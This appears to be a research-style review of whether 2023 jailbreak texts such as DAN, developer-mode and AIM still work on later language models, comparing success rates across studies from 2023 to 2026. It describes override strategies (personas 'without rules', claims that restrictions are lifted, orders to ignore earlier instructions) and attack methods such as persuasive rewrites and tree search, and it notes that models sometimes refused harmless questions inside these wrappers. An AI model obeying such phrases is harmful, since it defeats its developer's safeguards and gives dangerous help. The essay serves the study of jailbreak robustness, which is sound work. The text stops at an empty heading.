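# Whether fixed jailbreak phrases from 2023 still change how current language models behave

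## The 2023 phrases and what it means for one to work

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a language model help with something its developer trained it to refuse. In 2023 many jailbreaks were ready-made texts that users copied from a forum and pasted into ChatGPT or a rival chatbot, with their own question added at the end. In the most famous one, the user told the chatbot that it was DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character without rules. In another, the user claimed that the chatbot was running in a "developer mode" that had lifted its restrictions. Both often worked at the time. The models have changed a great deal since then, but the texts are still online and anyone can try them on a new model. Interpreting the result is harder, because "it still works" can mean several things.

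### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a very large amount of internet text. Refusal mostly comes from later training. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of ideal replies, then use reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores each reply according to what human raters preferred.

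Refusal training is the part of this process that deals with forbidden requests. In its simplest form, developers add pairs of a harmful request and a polite refusal to the ordinary training examples, which makes the model more likely to refuse such requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusal pairs made up only about 5% of the data, which was often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. But the model learns what to refuse from these examples, so a jailbreak can work by putting the same kind of request in a form that looks different.

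OpenAI's own researchers concede the weakness. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, write that earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent, and that this fails when the prompt obscures the intent. For GPT-5 they changed what the training rewards. On safety-related prompts, each reply earned

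reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A reply that clearly breaks the policy scores zero for safety and so earns nothing, however useful it is. A refusal that offers a sensible alternative can still earn something. The model therefore has a middle course between answering and declining, which is to give general guidance and leave out the dangerous detail. Anyone who counts refusals has to decide in advance where such a reply belongs.

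### How the texts arose and spread

According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old student who gave his name only as Walker posted the first DAN text on Reddit in December 2022, after seeing other users make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". Within days the text stopped working for some users, who reworded it until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023 a plain instruction to "pretend" was no longer enough, and DAN 5.0 added a game in which the chatbot lost points whenever it dropped the character and would supposedly cease to exist at zero.

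Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* dated DAN 5.0 to 4 February. An early academic study, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), lists DAN 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6 under 25 February and DAN 9.0 under 6 March. The 25 February date for DAN 5.0 is probably that of a copy. "The DAN prompt" is therefore a series of texts, and a test that does not specify the version is hard to repeat.

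Alex Albert, a computer science student, opened a website called Jailbreak Chat in early 2023, where visitors submitted jailbreak texts and voted on how well they worked. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, described the site and traced the word "jailbreak" to the removal of restrictions on iPhones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used the votes to simulate which text a novice would pick on a given day, and different texts dominated the simulated choices at different times. The votes measure popularity on one site and don't include anyone's actual chats.

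### The Shen corpus and its families

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreak prompts. Only 79 of the 15,140 came from Jailbreak Chat.

Shen and colleagues identified jailbreak prompts mainly by the labels that users had put on their own posts, such as a "Jailbreak" tag, and then checked by hand. Three people independently sorted a sample of 200 jailbreak and 200 ordinary prompts and agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). The labels show what the poster was trying to do but not whether the prompt worked, which Shen and colleagues also tested.

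Most of the contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so once, while 28 kept revising their texts for more than 100 days. New texts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. The collection misses the start of DAN, since its first DAN text dates from 8 January 2023 and Walker had posted his in December.

To find out which texts were versions of one another, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, and a clustering algorithm then sorted the texts into 131 groups. About nine in ten of these groups held fewer than nine texts. Eleven groups were larger, and they include these four families:

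| Family | What the text sets up | Typical words | Average length (tokens) | First and last seen in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona assertion | The model is a character without rules, such as DAN | dan, dude, character, tokens | 426 | 8 January, 11 October |
| Developer-mode claim | A special mode has lifted the model's restrictions | developer, mode, enabled | 934 | 8 February, 15 November |
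| Amoral adviser | The model plays a counsellor without scruples | aim, niccolo, illegal | 514 | 11 March, 7 December |
| Opposite answers | The model replies normally, then as a character who contradicts the first reply | second, way, betterdan | 454 | 8 January, 20 August |

The families overlap. The name "dan" is among the ten most typical words in four of the eleven large groups, so a text that contains it may not be the original persona assertion or even a close copy of it.

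### Wording, strategy and request

When someone pastes a DAN text and adds a question, the question is the request and the text around it is the wrapper. Wrappers can be long. Jailbreak prompts in the Shen corpus averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. The wrapper contains a fixed phrase, which is wording copied unchanged from a jailbreak text that circulated in 2023. It also has a strategy, which is how the wrapper is meant to work, such as through role-play or a claim of authority.

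One wrapper often combines several strategies. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* sorted the strategies into pretending, attention shifting (changing the apparent task) and privilege escalation (claiming a higher level of access), and found that privilege escalation often occurred together with pretending. Besides claiming a special mode, the developer-mode texts in the Shen corpus order the model to ignore its earlier instructions, suggest that its knowledge is out of date, and tell it to invent an answer when it has none.

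The strategy can stay the same even when the wording changes completely. People often ask chatbots to play characters for innocent reasons, and Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary role-play prompts.

Wording can also matter when the meaning stays the same. Willison (2026), a software blogger, reports experiments by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell on a different attack, in which the text imitates the style of a model's internal reasoning. When they changed the style but kept the meaning, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtained the forbidden help) fell from 61% to 10%. DAN texts may not behave the same way. Still, a researcher who paraphrases a 2023 phrase before testing it is testing the strategy and learns little about the phrase itself.

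It is easy to misjudge which part of a prompt caused a refusal. Shen and colleagues put the question "What is 1 + 1?" inside old wrappers that had stopped working on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a model used in ChatGPT. The model refused to answer. If the question had been dangerous, most observers would have blamed it for the refusal. A sum rules out that explanation, but the model could still have been reacting to the role-play or to the familiar wording. To separate these, one could put the same sum inside a newly written role-play with none of the 2023 language. If the model then answers 2, the old wording probably caused the first refusal. If it refuses again, the more likely cause is the role-play itself or some other feature that both wrappers share, such as their length.

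### The phrase effect

One refusal is an anecdote, so a test needs rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines to answer, and the phrase effect is a difference between two such rates:

phrase effect = refusal rate with the fixed phrase − refusal rate for the same requests with a matched control text.

If a model declines 40 of 200 requests (20%) with the control text and 50 of them (25%) with the fixed phrase, the phrase effect is +5 percentage points, so the phrase has made the model more likely to refuse. A negative value would mean more compliance, which is what the users of 2023 wanted. A value close to zero would mean no change, but the tester has to choose a number for "close" before seeing the results.

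The measured effect of a phrase depends on the control. If the control is the bare request, the difference includes the effects of the wording, the strategy and several hundred extra tokens. If the control is another role-play of the same length and layout but in new words, the difference comes mostly from the wording. Two experimenters could report opposite phrase effects for the same model because only one of them included the role-play in the control.

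Jailbreaks could already make a model refuse more in 2023. GPT-3.5 would write a set of political campaign emails when a user asked for them directly. Inside one jailbreak wrapper, it declined because the character it was playing had a different purpose, not because of safety concerns.

An attack can also fail without the model refusing. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply answered the question, so both a refusal and a vague description of the topic counted as failures. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, ChatGPT sometimes explained the program in a prompt without addressing the forbidden question. A fall in the attack success rate therefore does not necessarily mean an equal rise in the refusal rate.

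### The model and the product around it

ChatGPT is a product, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are models that OpenAI has run inside it. A product normally adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's text. It may also add filters, including an input filter that can reject the text before it reaches the model. The user then sees a refusal and can't easily tell whether the filter or the model produced it.

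NeMo-Guardrails, an open-source Nvidia toolkit that Shen and colleagues tested, can work this way. A guard model checks the question, and the main model receives it only if it passes. Other filters check the model's output. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Willison also describes, assess a reply as the model generates it and can stop it partway through.

Shen and colleagues suspected something similar when the model refused to add 1 and 1. They hypothesized that OpenAI had installed an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak texts, but from outside they could not see whether it was a separate filter or a change in the model. They were also testing a named version of the model rather than whatever the ChatGPT website was running that day. To be certain that nothing stands between them and the model, testers have to run its weights (the numbers that training produced) on their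 own hardware, which is possible only if the developer has released them.

### Why the phrases may have lost force, and where they may not

Jailbreak phrases were likely to become less effective once published, because a text that thousands of people copy unchanged is easy to collect as a training example and easy for a filter to match. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company learned from the ways people used its technology, and one commentator told Business Insider that users were helping OpenAI build its guardrails through their queries. Neither remark proves that DAN texts went into the training data, and OpenAI declined to comment on DAN when The Washington Post asked. But the timing is consistent with OpenAI having learned from such texts. By April 2023, Metz had reported that a text asking for an "evil confidant", which had worked on the original ChatGPT, appeared to work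 only occasionally on GPT-4.

The change that Yuan and colleagues describe could weaken the phrases even if nobody targeted them. A wrapper disguises the request, which should help less when training penalises harmful content in the reply. Under the same policy, the model should also refuse when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information alone would be acceptable. Pasting a text that demands illegal answers might therefore make a refusal more likely. This is an inference from the policy and needs to be tested.

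None of this applies to a model that nobody updates. A copy of Vicuna, an open model from March 2023, has the same weights today as when its user downloaded it. Newer small models may also differ considerably from one another. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three methods of refusal training to three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and found that the method changed how the model computes a refusal, so it would be risky to assume that a result from one small model holds for another. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a case in which a model began to refuse and then complied with a text invoking developer mode, though that text also told it to disregard its instructions.

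Modified models need separate treatment. NIST notes that people with access to a model's weights can fine-tune it until it stops refusing requests. If this removes every refusal, the model answers everything with or without DAN, so the phrase effect is zero. If some refusals remain, an old phrase may still get the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

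## The same phrases tested on successive models, 2023 to 2025

Researchers can check whether a jailbreak phrase still works by testing the same text on different models. Several groups did this in 2023, and one found that by November, adding the old texts to a question made a model less likely to answer than asking the question alone.

These studies mostly counted successful attacks rather than refusals, so their numbers generally rise when the phrase effect falls. A text that raises the success rate by 50 points would usually have a large negative phrase effect, because the model refuses less often.

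### One text, several models

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, took four popular texts from the Jailbreak Chat website in April 2023. AIM ("always intelligent and Machiavellian") belongs to the amoral-adviser family. Two others were developer-mode claims, one of which also asked for a rant about the request. The fourth, Evil Confidant, told the model to play a remorseless character. Wei and colleagues put 32 harmful requests inside each text, changed the company and model names to fit, and sent them to two OpenAI models and to Claude v1.3, a model from Anthropic. They labelled every reply by hand. These are the shares of requests that obtained a harmful answer on the topic:

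| Text around the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Developer mode | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Developer mode with rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% |

All the tests took place within eleven days, so the differences between columns come from the models, not the age of the texts. The models also differed when Wei and colleagues tried AIM with 317 more requests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 86% of them, and Claude to none.

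Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack failed completely on Claude, but their results include the 9% above, which is three requests out of 32. They suspected that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role-play. If so, the training was narrow, because at least one of their other attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

The harmful requests can't show whether AIM made Claude stricter or merely failed, because Claude refused all 32 of them without any wrapper and could not refuse more (a floor effect). Wei and colleagues also asked one harmless question, to which the answer was "unicorn". Claude answered it when asked plainly and inside either developer-mode text, but refused it inside AIM or Evil Confidant. Both OpenAI models answered it inside all four texts. A single question is weak evidence, but it suggests that a persona could already make a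 model refuse a harmless question in May 2023.

The position of a text also mattered. GPT-4 gave no harmful answers when Evil Confidant was sent as a user message, but when Wei and colleagues put its instructions in the system prompt, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of the requests. Repeating a test of an old phrase therefore requires the same placement as well as the same wording.

### The updates of spring 2023

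Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared versions of the same models. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and put each one to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with and without AIM. They too labelled the replies by hand. The table gives the share of questions that each version answered directly:

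| Model and version | Question alone | Question inside AIM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 21% | 78% | +57 points |
| GPT-4, June | 5% | 31% | +26 points |
| GPT-3.5, March | 2% | 100% | +98 points |
| GPT-3.5, June | 8% | 96% | +88 points |

The 78% for GPT-4 in March is close to the 75% that Wei and colleagues found with different questions. By June, OpenAI's updates had removed more than half of AIM's advantage on GPT-4 but very little of it on GPT-3.5.

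Even on GPT-4, whether AIM weakened depends on how its effect is measured. AIM multiplied the answer rate by about 3.7 in March and by about 6 in June, because the June version answered so few questions asked without it. Part of the fall in the answer rate with AIM therefore reflects the model becoming stricter overall.

Chen and colleagues thought that OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4. Another explanation is possible, because their other tests showed that the June version had also become worse at following simple formatting instructions. On one test its score fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, mostly because it capitalised an answer that it should have left in lower case. AIM is a list of instructions, some about the format of the reply, so a model that follows instructions less exactly might drop the persona even if nobody had trained it to.

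That spring, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* tested DAN itself with a different design, comparing successive versions of the text. The newest succeeded in all 200 attempts, while older ones succeeded less often. The study attributes this to OpenAI recognising and banning the older patterns. That may well be right, but users also kept the revisions that worked best, so the later texts could simply have been better. Separating the two explanations would require running the old texts on an older model as well.

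### The reversal of November 2023

Shen and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They took the 11 large groups of texts in their corpus and chose five from each: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest of its group, and two at random. That made 55 texts. For the questions, they took 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each, and checked them by hand. They asked every question five times inside every text, which comes to

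13 × 30 × 5 × 55 = 107,250 attempts per model.

They also asked the questions with no wrapper. Without this control, a falling success rate might only mean that the model had become stricter in general.

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, and added 129 texts drawn from the smaller groups in the corpus. The success rates were:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | 55 texts from large groups, average | Most effective of the 55 | 129 texts from small groups, average |
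|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

The texts from the large groups raised the success rate by 27.5 points in March and 25.8 points in June. In November they lowered it by 31.3 points, while the rate for plain questions barely changed.

In November, questions with one of the texts added succeeded 10% of the time on average, compared with about 42% for the plain questions. The effect had reversed, and adding a text now made success much less likely. In March, 37 of the 55 texts had succeeded more than 80% of the time, but by November 39 of the 55 succeeded less than 10% of the time.

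Grading errors were too small to explain the 57-point drop between June and November. Shen and colleagues used another language model, ChatGLM, to decide whether each reply answered the question, and it agreed with human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400. Some of the 55 texts dated from the autumn, after the March model came out, so the March figure is a poor guide to what users experienced that month. This doesn't affect the comparison between versions, which all received the same texts.

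The same November version refused to add 1 and 1 when the request was wrapped in old jailbreak texts. Shen and colleagues do not give a rate for those refusals, so it is unknown how many of the texts caused them. Still, the refusals are consistent with Claude's refusal to name a unicorn.

### Which requests lost their answers

The success rate for plain questions was as high as 41% because the topics forbidden by OpenAI's 2023 policy included tailored legal, financial and medical advice and political campaigning, and GPT-3.5 answered most questions about those. In March it answered 97% of the plain questions about lobbying, but fewer than 1% of those about fraud.

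The jailbreak texts had most of their effect on the March model in scenarios where it usually refused plain questions. In six of the 13 scenarios (illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations), it answered only about 9% of plain questions on average, and the texts raised that to about 60%. In the other seven, they raised the average from about 69% to about 76%.

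The November result is an average over all 13 scenarios, but it still limits what the success rates could have been in the permissive and strict groups. If the plain-question rates in each scenario stayed near their March levels, as the steady overall average suggests, the reversal must have happened in the seven permissive scenarios. Even if every successful attack in November fell within those seven, the success rate there would be only 19%, compared with 69% for plain questions. For the six strict scenarios, the same calculation allows anything from 0% to 22%. That range includes the plain-question rate of 9%, so an old text may have made the November model either less likely or slightly more likely to help with malware.

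A single model can show both effects. When Shen and colleagues ran the same 55 texts on PaLM 2, a Google model, the average success rate rose only from 52.8% to 55.5%. But the rate rose from 13% to 49% for illegal activity and fell from 99% to 72% for political lobbying, so the average alone would not show either change.

### Was it the wording?

When Shen and colleagues lightly reworded the texts, the success rate of the most effective one on the November model rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and the average rose from 10.3% to at most 38.8%. Light rewording leaves the strategy almost unchanged, so it should have made little difference if the model had learned to reject all role-play of this kind. Much of the model's resistance must therefore have depended on the familiar wording.

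Rewording removed most of the texts' average disadvantage against plain questions, but the new average was still no better than their 41.6% and was well below June's 67.1%. The strategy still worked for some individual texts, which did much better than the average (85.7% in one case).

The average success rate of jailbreaks from small groups fell almost as far as that of the famous ones, although three still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November. This drop would be unexpected if OpenAI had blocked only the most widely copied jailbreaks. Jailbreak writers may have borrowed heavily from one another, so that a safeguard built around the popular texts also caught many obscure ones. Another possible reason is that the safeguard responded to something broader than exact wording. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

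### Training or filter

OpenAI could have produced the November results by training the model to refuse old jailbreak phrases, or by putting a filter in front of an unchanged model. Either method would leave plain questions unaffected, block "1 + 1" when it came with a jailbreak phrase, and work less reliably when the phrase was reworded.

Shen and colleagues suspect that a safeguard detects jailbreak texts before they reach the model, but this is a guess, and so is Chen and colleagues' "safety layer". All of these researchers used the OpenAI models through the company's API (the interface through which programs send text to a model and receive its reply), so they could not tell from a reply which component had produced it. Comparing versions therefore cannot separate a change in the model's training from a change in the provider's filters.

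If a filter blocked the old phrases, they would be as effective as before for anyone who uses the same model without the filter. Resistance that comes from training is in the model's weights, so it would remain wherever the model is used.

Testing several releases of one open model family on one's own hardware avoids the problem. In *Evolving Security in LLMs*, Wei, Shang and Bai (2026) used this type of design. They tested the same four attack methods on ten models, including Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 generations and three successive versions of Mistral 7B, and ran some of the open models on their own hardware. The attacks included ciphers and automatically generated prompts rather than unaltered DAN and developer-mode texts, so the study is more useful here for its method than as evidence about the 2023 phrases.

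It also warns about graders. On 2,000 replies that people had already labelled, OpenAI's moderation model caught only 23% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model, caught 86%. If one team tested an old model using GPT-4o mini as the grader and another tested its successor using the moderation model, the measured attack success rate could fall by more than two thirds even if the two tested models behaved identically.

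### Retests after 2023

Later work provides more evidence about how models change than about DAN. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) retested a range of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, all but one began to decline in effectiveness at the 16 February test, which the study attributes to an update that improved the model's safety training. The exception was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's replies. One exception is too little evidence to conclude that adaptable attacks keep working after updates and fixed ones don't. Results on GPT-4 were steadier over the same period.

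OpenAI often made safety changes of this kind without release notes, according to *JailbreakRadar*, so a tester who records only the name "GPT-3.5" may be comparing two different models without knowing it. The same problem arose with ChatGPT-5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested that model twice, two months apart, through the same API name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They did not test the 2023 phrases, but the same change could have affected a retest of DAN on that service.

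Answers also vary randomly between runs of the same version. When Chen and colleagues ran each of two versions of GPT-3.5 twice on the same opinion survey, 2.8% of the answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. This randomness could easily produce a difference of two or three points between versions, but not the fall that Shen and colleagues measured.

None of these later studies asks a newer model the same questions with and without the 2023 persona texts. The evidence for a reversal therefore comes almost entirely from one version of GPT-3.5. A single harmless question to Claude v1.3 adds weak support.

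## Attack tests on the models of 2026

In March 2023, wrapping sensitive questions in AIM raised the share that GPT-3.5 answered by 98 percentage points. Such wrappers now almost never get harmful help from the leading commercial models researchers have tried them on, although they still work on some small open models. It is less clear whether they make current commercial models less likely to comply than the plain request would, as they did with the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. People who attack current models mostly want to know which attacks succeed, and they rarely report how often the plain request succeeds.

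### Old wrappers on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

The largest of these tests comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) put 7,826 harmful requests to two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later to a third, Fable 5.1. The requests covered ten areas, including fraud, malware and election interference.

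Some of the attacks were static, meaning that a program changed every request in a fixed way, regardless of the model's replies. Of the six kinds of change, two disguised the letters of the request (base64 encoding and ciphers), one split the request into pieces, one put examples in front of it, one asked for a Wikipedia article, and one was a role-play in the style of DAN.

In the other attacks, a second language model wrote a new prompt for each request. With PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), that model rewrites the request once, using a technique such as an appeal to authority. With TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), it drafts several prompts, drops the ones that seem to be failing and develops the rest. Franco also ran PAIR, but only on some of the topics. The table shows how many attempts obtained harmful help:

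| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six static changes, including DAN-style role-play | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite (PAP) | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Tree search (TAP) | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |

Franco gives no separate figure for the role-play. But 46,956 is exactly six times 7,826, so each kind of change presumably ran once on every request. Even if the role-play had produced all the successes, its success rate would have been only

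80 ÷ 7,826 = 1.0% on Opus 4.8, and 17 ÷ 7,826 = 0.2% on Fable 5.

The role-play can have raised the measured success rate by at most about 1 percentage point on Opus 4.8 and 0.2 points on Fable 5. Those limits assume that none of the plain requests succeeded, because Franco does not report how often they did.

The results do not similarly limit how much the role-play could have lowered the success rate. If Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 3% of the plain requests, the role-play would have lowered the rate by about two points or more, and the table would look the same. A rate of 3% is possible because some of the requests concern medical, legal and financial advice, which models often give. Franco remarks that none of the successful requests printed in the paper works when stated plainly, but those are a handful of examples. Sending all 7,826 requests without a wrapper would have supplied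 the missing comparison and lengthened the static test by only a sixth.

### New wording does better

Franco concludes that disguising a request is no longer a viable attack on frontier models (the most capable models available). On Opus 4.8, TAP's success rate was about 50 times that of the static changes. That ratio overstates the gap, because one TAP attempt can use many prompts for the same request, while a static attempt uses one. Together, the six static changes succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%, so TAP's success rate per request was at least eight times as high.

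PAP offers a fairer comparison, since it also sends one prompt and doesn't use the reply. It succeeded about 18 times as often as the static changes on Opus 4.8 and about 12 times as often on Fable 5. PAP's techniques include role-play and appeals to authority, the main strategies of the DAN and developer-mode texts, but PAP writes a new text to suit each request.

TAP's results suggest the same thing. About half of its successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, before the attacking model had much chance to learn from refusals, so writing a new prompt seems to have mattered at least as much as persistence. In 2023, Shen and colleagues had already found that light rewording made old jailbreak texts somewhat effective again.

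However, a rewritten prompt usually differs from a familiar one in more than its wording. In the successful attacks that Franco describes, the prompt gave a plausible reason for the request, such as authorised security testing. DAN texts give no such reason and just state that the rules no longer apply. PAP's advantage could come from the plausible reason, the unfamiliar wording or both. Testing a fixed text that includes the same reason, pasted unchanged around every request, would help to separate the two effects.

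### What the judges counted

During the attacks, a fast scoring model flagged replies that looked harmful. Five other language models then read the flagged replies, and Franco counted an attack as a success only if at least four of the five models agreed that the reply was harmful. The five differed widely in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the flagged replies, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%.

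The number of judges who must agree has a large effect on the headline rates. For PAP and TAP combined, Opus 4.8's rate was 5.76% when four of the five judges had to agree. It would have been 10.39% if one judge had been enough and 1.37% if agreement had to be unanimous. The static result is less sensitive to the panel. An earlier version of the study used three judges and required two votes, and its static counts were 85 for Opus 4.8 and 21 for Fable 5, close to the later 80 and 17. Both panels received only what the fast scorer had flagged, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

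Empty replies are a bigger problem for anyone studying refusals. On the PAP and TAP prompts, Opus 4.8 returned some text 91.0% of the time and Fable 5 only 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that often returns nothing will look robust. When Franco left out the empty replies, TAP's success rates on the two models were almost equal, at 10.13% and 9.74%. There is no such breakdown for the static attacks, and empty replies may also explain Fable 5's lower count there.

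Franco treats an empty reply as the model declining to engage. But the prompts reached both models through a hosted gateway, so an empty reply could also come from a filter. Despite its size, the test therefore cannot show whether training or a filter stopped the DAN-style role-play.

The Fable 5 result may not carry over to Fable 5.1, which was never tested with the static attacks. PAP's success rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer model to write the prompts in the second round, which may explain part of the rise. On child-safety requests, however, TAP's success rate fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. A later version can evidently be weaker against one attack and stronger against another, so Fable 5.1's response to DAN has to be tested directly.

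### A pilot with the original DAN text

Failure First, a research programme on adversarial AI safety, ran a much smaller test but identified the wording of its prompts more clearly. It collected 64 attack prompts from different years, including 17 DAN-type persona prompts. One of these used what the programme describes as the original text from December 2022.

The first part of the test ran two small models on local hardware, without a provider's filter. Each model received five DAN prompts. Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3.2 billion parameters, complied with none, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters complied with three.

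Five trials per model provide very little evidence. Zero successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as high as 52%, and three successes with a rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. If both models had the same true rate, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in six. Failure First calls its findings preliminary.

DeepSeek-R1 complied with nine of the 25 attack prompts in the pilot, including three of the five newest ones. The pilot also did not test the harmful requests on their own, so the model may simply have been willing to answer many of them with or without DAN.

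Whether the original DAN text succeeded also depends on the definition of success. The model responded to a request about a weapon with a vague and largely inaccurate answer. Failure First argues that the attack still works because the model was trying to comply. But its own definition of compliance requires harmful content that someone could act on, so a stricter grader might have rejected the answer, which would leave two successes out of five.

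Failure First reports a tentative pattern in which older attacks have lost more effectiveness than newer ones. The Llama results fit this pattern, since DAN never succeeded and the newest attacks succeeded two times out of five. The DeepSeek results don't, because DAN and the newest attacks each succeeded three times.

The programme then ran all 64 prompts on two larger models through the developers' own coding tools: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in Codex and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. None of the prompts, including the 17 DAN texts, succeeded on GPT-5.2. The true success rate of such texts could still be nearly 20%, but it is very unlikely to be close to the 2023 rates.

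On Claude Sonnet 4.5 the success rate was close to zero, but Anthropic's filter stopped 18 of the 64 prompts before they reached the model. Ten of those 18 were among the 12 cipher prompts, so the filter stopped at most eight of the 17 DAN texts, and at least nine reached the model and failed there. This is one of the few results on a commercial model that provide evidence about the model itself, separate from its input filter, although the coding tool may have added its own instructions.

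### Refusals counted as successes

Failure First first graded the replies with a program that looked for keywords, and then had the replies read more carefully. The two methods gave very different success rates:

| Model | Keyword program | After closer reading |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 80% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 | 32% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | about 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 0% |

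The keyword program rated GPT-5.2 almost as easy to attack as a model with 1.5 billion parameters, because it reacted to the style of a reply and could not assess the content. GPT-5.2 often wrote long, well-organised refusals. When a prompt contained a coded request, the model would decode the request, describe it and then decline, which the program misclassified as help.

The same program could also miss a real success. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, wrote one reply that began and ended with a refusal but gave the forbidden information in between, and the program counted it as a refusal. Franco noticed something similar in a sample of Fable 5.1 replies that all the judges had agreed were successes. About a fifth of them opened with refusing, defensive or educational language and then supplied what the attacker wanted.

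Grading matters especially for the 2023 texts, because several of them call for two replies, one normal and one in character. A model can refuse in the first and comply in the second. A grader that searches for refusal wording or reads only the opening will count such a response as safe. Any measurement of the phrases' effect needs a rule for these double replies, and the grader has to read them to the end.

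The closer reading also has weaknesses. Gemini, Google's model, graded the replies from the two large models, and nobody had checked its grades against human ones. For the small models, Failure First says in one place that Claude and Gemini did the grading and in another that humans did. A few grading errors probably wouldn't erase the large gap on GPT-5.2, but on the small models, changing one label moves a DAN result by 20 points.

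### The 2023 texts on small open models

The clearest evidence that the old wording can still work comes from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026). To test a defence against jailbreaks, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues needed attacks that succeed on undefended models. They chose 12, including the same four texts that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had tested in 2023: AIM, Evil Confidant and two developer-mode claims.

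Assogba and colleagues ran the attacks on four open models: Gemma 2 in two sizes (2 and 9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They included an attack only if it succeeded at least 30% of the time on at least one of these models, so each of the four old texts must have done so. They do not give the rate for each text, so readers can't tell which texts worked on which models. The set has no DAN text, and the selection rule would have excluded one that scored below 30% on all four models.

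The published scores are averages over all 12 attacks. A grading tool from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, scored how much harmful help each reply gave. On a scale from 0 to 100, the undefended models averaged between 32.5 (Llama 3.1) and 46.7 (Qwen 2.5). These averages are not estimates for the 2023 texts, because half of the 12 attacks disguised or rewrote the request, mostly by persuasion, and the selection rule had already removed attacks that didn't work.

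Adaptive attacks did better than the old wrappers on the small models too. When Assogba and colleagues used PAIR, the average harm score rose to between 78 and 83 on all four. Both kinds of attack work on these models, whereas on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 only the attacks that write new prompts had much success.

### After further training

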